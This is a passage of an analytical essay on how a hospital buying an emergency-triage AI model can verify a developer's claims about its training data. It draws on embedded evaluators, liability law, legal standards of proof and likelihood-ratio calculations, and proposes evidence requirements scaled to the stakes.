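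Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes an unusual condition in Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. If an evaluator at the hospital's developer worked under this rule and an engineer mentioned the fourth clinic, the evaluator would have to find the files or ask the developer to confirm the story before telling anyone outside.

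Critics also object to limits on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not already on an approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

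This work partly covers training data. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive training and evaluation data where an assessment needs it. Apollo will use relevant data to study whether training encouraged models to work against their developers' intentions. But the announced assessments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, not whether OpenAI had a licence for its data or declared every source. Anthropic gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, so an evaluator there could see such information and still be unable to tell the hospital about it.

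Provenance may be easier for evaluators to assess than the questions they now work on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI safety is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could verify or disprove. The hospital developer's five claims are much closer to being claims of that kind. An evaluator with access to the company's storage and training logs could search for undeclared datasets now, if the developer agreed to include that search in the evaluation.

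Companies have not settled how to pay for such work. Anthropic also has a paid evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

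### What a public inspector could add

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have a stronger position because they work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or cancel an awkward inquiry. In the US, fees from banks fund much of this work, but a bank cannot withhold its fee to punish an examiner. The drawback for customers is that US examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

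An inspector of training data with similar powers could demand records from the clinics as well as the developer. This would help most with origin and rights claims, which depend on events outside the company. It would also help people who have no contract with the developer, such as the fourth clinic's patients. But the inspector would be useful to a small clinic buying the same model only if it published at least whether each claim had passed.

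Such an inspector would still have to decide where to look, and agencies have struggled to enforce even existing disclosure laws and nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues suggest that the push to verify a disclosure may have to come from consumers, data workers or data vendors who know it is wrong. Those people therefore need a safe way to report to the inspector.

### Who should pay, and who should face punishment

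If 3,000 notes came from a fourth clinic, it seems reasonable for the developer to pay to replace the model, even if it made an honest mistake, because it chose the suppliers and could have checked them. A warranty in the contract can require the developer to pay if the statement is false, regardless of fault. If a clinic deceived the developer with a forged agreement, the developer can try to recover the money from the clinic.

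Punishment should depend on what the developer knew. The False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly" would cover a developer who lied, or who noticed an unfamiliar clinic code and deliberately avoided asking about it, but not one who checked carefully and was deceived. A court can tell these cases apart only if the developer recorded its checks at the time.

Making a person with authority sign by name gives them a reason to ask questions first. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison. An executive cannot personally examine 40,000 notes, but could sign for the whole attestation and collect signed statements from the people who exported, filtered and combined the data. The hospital should be able to question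 those people too, as defendants can question the analyst who certified a drug test.

Records need a minimum retention period, because a developer that has deleted the original files cannot show who made the mistake. US auditors must keep the papers from a public company's audit for seven years. The EU's AI Act requires ten years' retention of the technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients. Keeping the notes themselves for that long would create a privacy risk. The clinics could hold the original exports, which they need to protect anyway, while the developer keeps the hashes, agreements and logs.

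Whistleblower protection should cover the staff of clinics and data vendors as well as the developer's own employees. The AI Act extends the EU's general protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also has whistleblower rules, but they focus on catastrophic risks, so a report about a missing licence for triage notes would probably not be covered. Wider protection could encourage some mistaken reports, but an inspector could test many of them with little work by asking a clinic to look up a few dozen notes.

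Small developers have good reason to worry about cost. A company that buys a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on three clinics' notes cannot audit the billions of web pages used to train the original model. It can pass on the original developer's statement and say that it has not checked it. For the clinical notes, the hospital could ask for *agreed-upon procedures*, in which an accountant runs tests the client has chosen and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. Tracing 60 notes and telephoning three clinics would cost much less than a full audit and would answer the question about the fourth clinic.

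Trade secrets are a reason to restrict who reads a report, but a weak reason to prevent the check. An auditor can examine a secret list of sources and give the hospital the details under a confidentiality agreement. The public would learn less, possibly much less, as METR's redacted report shows. The hospital should at least insist that the auditor disclose what the developer withheld and how that affected the conclusion.

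A harder problem is that liability may lead developers to disclose less, as copyright litigation already seems to have done. The hospital can counter this by writing the questions itself and accepting "we do not know" as an answer. Developers would face a penalty for falsely claiming to have checked something but not for admitting a gap, though an admitted gap might lower the price or lead to a further check.

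The law can also reward prompt correction. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce damages from three times the government's loss to two times if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, cooperates fully, and does so before any case or investigation that it knows of has begun. That option existed when MORSECORP's consultant calculated the score of −142, but the company left the old score in place for almost a year. The hospital's contract should therefore also require the auditor to report any error it finds in the developer's statement directly to the hospital.

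## How strong should the evidence be before someone relies on it?

Suppose the hospital's auditor traces 60 notes to the clinics' records, calls all three clinics and finds nothing wrong. Whether that is enough depends on how much the hospital would lose by trusting a false claim, compared with what it would gain by trusting a true one. For a model that affects emergency care, the hospital should be at least 95% sure the claim is true, and a signed statement alone will rarely justify that much confidence.

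### Why courts use different standards

US courts have three main standards of proof. In most civil cases, the party making a claim must prove it by a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. The proposed Rule 104 would state the same test for admissibility. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a higher standard, which courts use for deportation and many fraud cases. A criminal conviction requires proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*.

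The U.S. Supreme Court explained the differences in Addington v. Texas (1979), in which a mother asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. When two parties dispute money, they share the risk of a mistake about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of that risk, because a wrongful conviction does so much harm. The son could lose his liberty, so the Court required more than a preponderance. But it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it.

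Some legal scholars express the standards as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives typical figures of over 50% for a preponderance of the evidence, 75–80% for clear and convincing evidence, and 90% or 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The 90% figure follows if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

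### A threshold for the hospital

The hospital can work out its own threshold in the same way. Let *B* be what it gains by relying on a true claim, *L* what it loses by relying on a false one, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. If it gains and loses nothing by declining, relying on the claim is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is positive only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

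If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 19 times the gain, it is 95%.

Doctors have a similar rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the hospital's formula with *H* in place of *L*. They also report that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the model's.

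If the hospital counts only its own financial losses, it will set the threshold too low, because its patients would suffer most from bad triage. Suppose the hospital would lose 19*B* and the harm to patients would be another 80*B*. Counting both raises the threshold to 99%. Rejecting a good model might also make patients wait longer, so *B* should include what patients would gain from using one.

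Even a complete count of benefits and harms lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. The fourth clinic's patients never agreed to share their notes, and faster triage at a different hospital doesn't help them. In Addington, the Court refused to make an individual share the risk of error equally with society when the individual stood to lose far more. The hospital should therefore buy the model only if there was permission to use the notes, however much its own patients would benefit.

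### How much a signature or an audit adds

Evidence supports a claim when it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong that support is. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* applies it to firearms examiners, dividing the share of same-source pairs that receive a given verdict by the share of different-source pairs that receive it. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

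Suppose the hospital starts out 80% sure, or at odds of 4 to 1, that the three clinics supplied all 40,000 notes. Suppose also that every developer with a true claim would sign a statement, and so would 90% of those with a false claim, since mistaken developers sign sincerely and most liars sign anyway. A signed statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which raises the odds to about 4.4 to 1 and makes the hospital about 82% sure.

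If an audit passes every true claim and 10% of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10. From the same starting point of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a pass raises the odds to 40 to 1, or about 98%. The hospital needs 95%, or 19 to 1, so a weaker audit would also be enough if it passed no more than 21% of false claims.

The chance that a claim is false after passing the audit depends on how likely it was to be true beforehand, as well as on the 10% chance that a false claim passes. Among 100 developers like this one, 80 would have true claims and pass, and two of the other 20 would also pass, so about 2% of the passing claims would be false. If 20 of the 100 had true claims, eight of the 28 that passed would be false, or 29%. Lawyers call confusing these two chances the prosecutor's fallacy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 5% of unrelated people would match the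 blood at a crime scene, and jurors may wrongly conclude that a matching defendant is 95% likely to be its source. If the defendant was 1% likely to be the source before the match, the match raises that to about 17%.

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. With a 95% threshold, this audit could change the hospital's decision, because the hospital should decline the model at 80%, before the audit, and buy it at 98%, after a pass. Buying only after a pass gives the hospital an 80% chance of gaining *B* and a 2% chance of losing 19*B*, for an average gain of 0.42*B*. If the model would save the hospital $1 million, the audit is worth up to $420,000.

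### Two audits with the same weakness

If the hospital counts the harm to patients and sets its threshold at 99%, one audit is not enough. If it adds a second audit that is just as good and makes unrelated mistakes, the two together would let through only 1% of false claims. But both auditors may miss the same kind of false claim, and then more would get through.

Courts have made serious mistakes by assuming that events were independent. At Sally Clark's trial for murdering her two baby sons, a paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths, although a genetic or environmental cause could have affected both children. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) leaves open whether jurors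 should treat likelihood ratios from several experts as independent.

Suppose both of the hospital's auditors compare the notes with the clinics' own records. Neither auditor will notice if a clinic copied another clinic's notes into its record system before exporting them. If 5% of false claims are of this kind, and each audit still misses 10% of all false claims, the results are as follows.

| Evidence, starting from 80% | False claims that pass | Belief after a pass |
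|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | 90% | 81.6% |
| One audit | 10% | 97.6% |
| Two independent audits | 1% | 99.8% |
| Two audits with the shared weakness | 5.3% | 98.7% |
| Any number of audits with that weakness | At least 5% | At most 98.8% |

The hospital could not reach 99% with any number of these audits, so it would do better to pay for a different kind of check, such as comparing the number of notes with the number of patients the clinic billed.

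If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it is only 77% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. In practice, a developer who is careless about one claim is probably careless about others, so the probability that all five are true is likely between 77% and 95%. The hospital should estimate that probability before buying.

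### A proposed minimum for each claim

When the stakes are low, the formula can justify relying on a claim without any evidence about the particular developer. For example, a buyer whose threshold is 50% could rely on a claim just because 80% of developers make true claims. Courts are uneasy about similar reasoning. In a well-known hypothetical case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any one spectator probably didn't pay, but it seems wrong to hold that person liable based on the numbers alone.

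A buyer who trusts a developer because of such numbers isn't being unfair to the developer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument by Dahlman that verdicts based only on group statistics give people no reason to obey the law, because the verdict is the same whether or not they broke it. Similarly, if buyers trust every developer equally, developers gain nothing by being careful. Buyers should therefore ask for some specific evidence even when the stakes are low.

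The table below is a proposal, and no law or standard requires these levels. Low stakes means a threshold of up to about 75%, such as for a model that drafts staff newsletters. Medium stakes means about 90%, such as for a model that drafts letters a doctor corrects before sending. High stakes means 95% or more, such as for a model used in emergency triage. Each level includes the requirements of the level before it and adds more.

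| Claim | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A signed list of named sources, with dates, counts and any facts the developer did not check | A custody log, and signed statements from suppliers where they exist | An independent auditor traces random samples in both directions and contacts suppliers directly |
| Rights | The licence or agreement for each source, and who read it | Copies of the agreements, confirmed by the suppliers | A lawyer checks that each supplier had the right to agree |
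| Integrity | A hash of the data and a list of changes | Hashes from both sides of each handover, with the original files kept | An examiner repeats the filtering and looks for planted material in the originals |
| Exclusion | The method and result of a search for test items | An outside search that includes near-duplicates, with a measured miss rate | New test items, written after the developer has committed to the model file |
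| Binding | A signed statement with the hashes of the data and the model | Training logs and checkpoints from an isolated platform | An independent replay of all fine-tuning, and a witnessed record of pretraining |

The high-stakes requirement for the exclusion claim is one of the easiest to meet, because the hospital can write new test cases itself. The requirement for the binding claim is the hardest, because few developers could supply a witnessed record of pretraining today, and replaying a sample of training steps can miss a small addition to the data.

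When the hospital can't get strong enough evidence, it can reduce what it would lose if the claim were false. For example, nurses could decide how urgent each case is before they read the model's draft. If the best available evidence leaves the hospital 90% sure of a claim, it can still rely on the claim once *L* is below 9*B*.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

The 80%, 90% and 10% in the hospital example are invented, and a real buyer would also have to guess some of its figures. Guessing is less risky if the buyer checks how far off a guess could be without changing the decision. With a 95% threshold, one audit is enough if the hospital was at least 66% sure beforehand, so it doesn't need to settle whether it started at 75% or 85%.

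The audit's pass rate for false claims matters more. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object to experts giving jurors a likelihood ratio to use as their own, because the ratio depends on the expert's personal choices, such as how likely the expert considers each way a claim could be false. Suppose the audit passes 5% of false claims caused by carelessness and 40% of those caused by fraud. An auditor who thinks one in seven false claims is fraudulent will report an overall pass rate of 10%. A hospital that thinks half are fraudulent should use 22.5%, which leaves it just under 95% sure that the claim is true.

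Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) reply in a commentary that the likelihood ratio is the only logical measure of the value of evidence. They consider adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss. The combined evidence is then half as probable as the original evidence, whether the claim is true or false. Since the coin toss shouldn't change the value of the evidence, that value can depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

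The two positions are closer than they look. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), a follow-up to Lund and Iyer's paper, explains that they were concerned about experts passing on their own ratios and were not proposing a different measure. The hospital should therefore ask its auditor for separate pass rates for careless and fraudulent claims, and combine them itself.

Someone can measure those rates by giving the auditor datasets with known faults, much as PCAST wanted for fingerprint examiners. If the auditor missed two of 20, the measured rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. A 28% rate would leave the hospital about 93% sure. Missing 10 of 100 would be more reassuring, because the plausible range would stay below the 21% limit. Planted faults may be easier to find than a real fraud, so the hospital should allow some margin.

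Using words instead of numbers would still involve guesswork. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, calculated likelihood ratios from tests in which examiners compared photographs of faces. Some forensic scales use "strong support" for ratios of 1,000 to 10,000. In one of the tests, the highest ratio for any pair of photographs was about 27, but more than half of the examiners chose "strong support" for that pair. An auditor who writes "high confidence" without an error rate may be overstating the evidence just as badly.

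### Why courts resist numbers

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a robbery case in Washington, D.C., in which the only evidence against a boy was the testimony of a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeals court reversed the finding of guilt, partly because a survey had found that judges wanted more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

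English judges have objected too. After a fire at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes, the trial judge thought neither a discarded cigarette nor an electrical fault was a likely cause, but he blamed the cigarette because the fault was much less likely. Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, warned that ruling out alternatives may reveal only the least unlikely cause, so a court must still ask whether that cause is more likely than not. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The burden of proof and competing theories on causation* (2013), Toulson also called it "intrinsically unsound" to give each possible cause a percentage and look for one above 50%. Even so, English judges have sometimes expressed the civil standard as a number since 1974, according to a speech published by the UK Supreme Court.

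Verbal standards can be ambiguous. In a 1971 survey, about a third of judges equated reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, a third with 90% or 95%, and a third with 80%. McCauliff, who later surveyed federal judges, concluded that such ambiguity confuses the people the standards are meant to help. In a 1985 experiment, changing the legal definition of the standard had no effect on mock jurors' verdicts, but when the standard was stated as 51%, 71% or 91%, they acquitted more often at the higher percentages.

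A hospital can use numbers more freely than a court because it does not have to justify a verdict against anyone, but it should not let a calculation override a plain warning sign. Allen and Stein argue that courts should, and usually do, compare how well each side's story explains the evidence. Suppose the audit finds nothing wrong but, according to the log, one person approved 14,000 notes in an hour. The developer's story then makes little sense, and the hospital should find out why before it uses the 98% figure.

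The hospital can also ask Toulson's final question. If the developer offers three explanations for an unfamiliar clinic code, the hospital can conclude that the developer has not proved its claim. It does not have to accept the least unlikely explanation.

### Would the requirements exclude open projects?

A leading AI company can pay for auditors, lawyers and an isolated training platform, but a small project that gives its model away may not be able to afford any of them. Strict requirements could therefore favour the companies that publish least about their data. A standard may also be too strict for anyone to meet, which is one reason the Supreme Court rejected the highest standard of proof in Addington.

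Buyers can avoid some of this unfairness by accepting any evidence that is just as likely to expose a false claim. A project that publishes its training data lets outsiders search it, which could replace part of a private audit. The decision to publish is itself evidence. Suppose half of the developers with true claims would publish their data, but only 10% of those with false claims would, because they fear exposure. The likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise the hospital's belief from 80% to about 95% before anyone searched the data. The project would still need separate evidence for the binding claim.

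Whoever puts a model to a high-stakes use should pay for the high-stakes checks. If a company builds a triage product on a free model, the company should pay for the audit, since it chose the use and will earn the money. The volunteers who made the model would have to supply only the evidence needed for low-stakes uses, most of which they can produce from their own records.

Some open models would still be excluded from emergency care because nobody would pay to check them. The loss would be greatest for small hospitals that can't afford the alternatives. Excluding these models is easier to justify than exposing emergency patients to the risk of an unchecked one, but that is no reason for regulators to demand the same evidence for a model that drafts newsletters.
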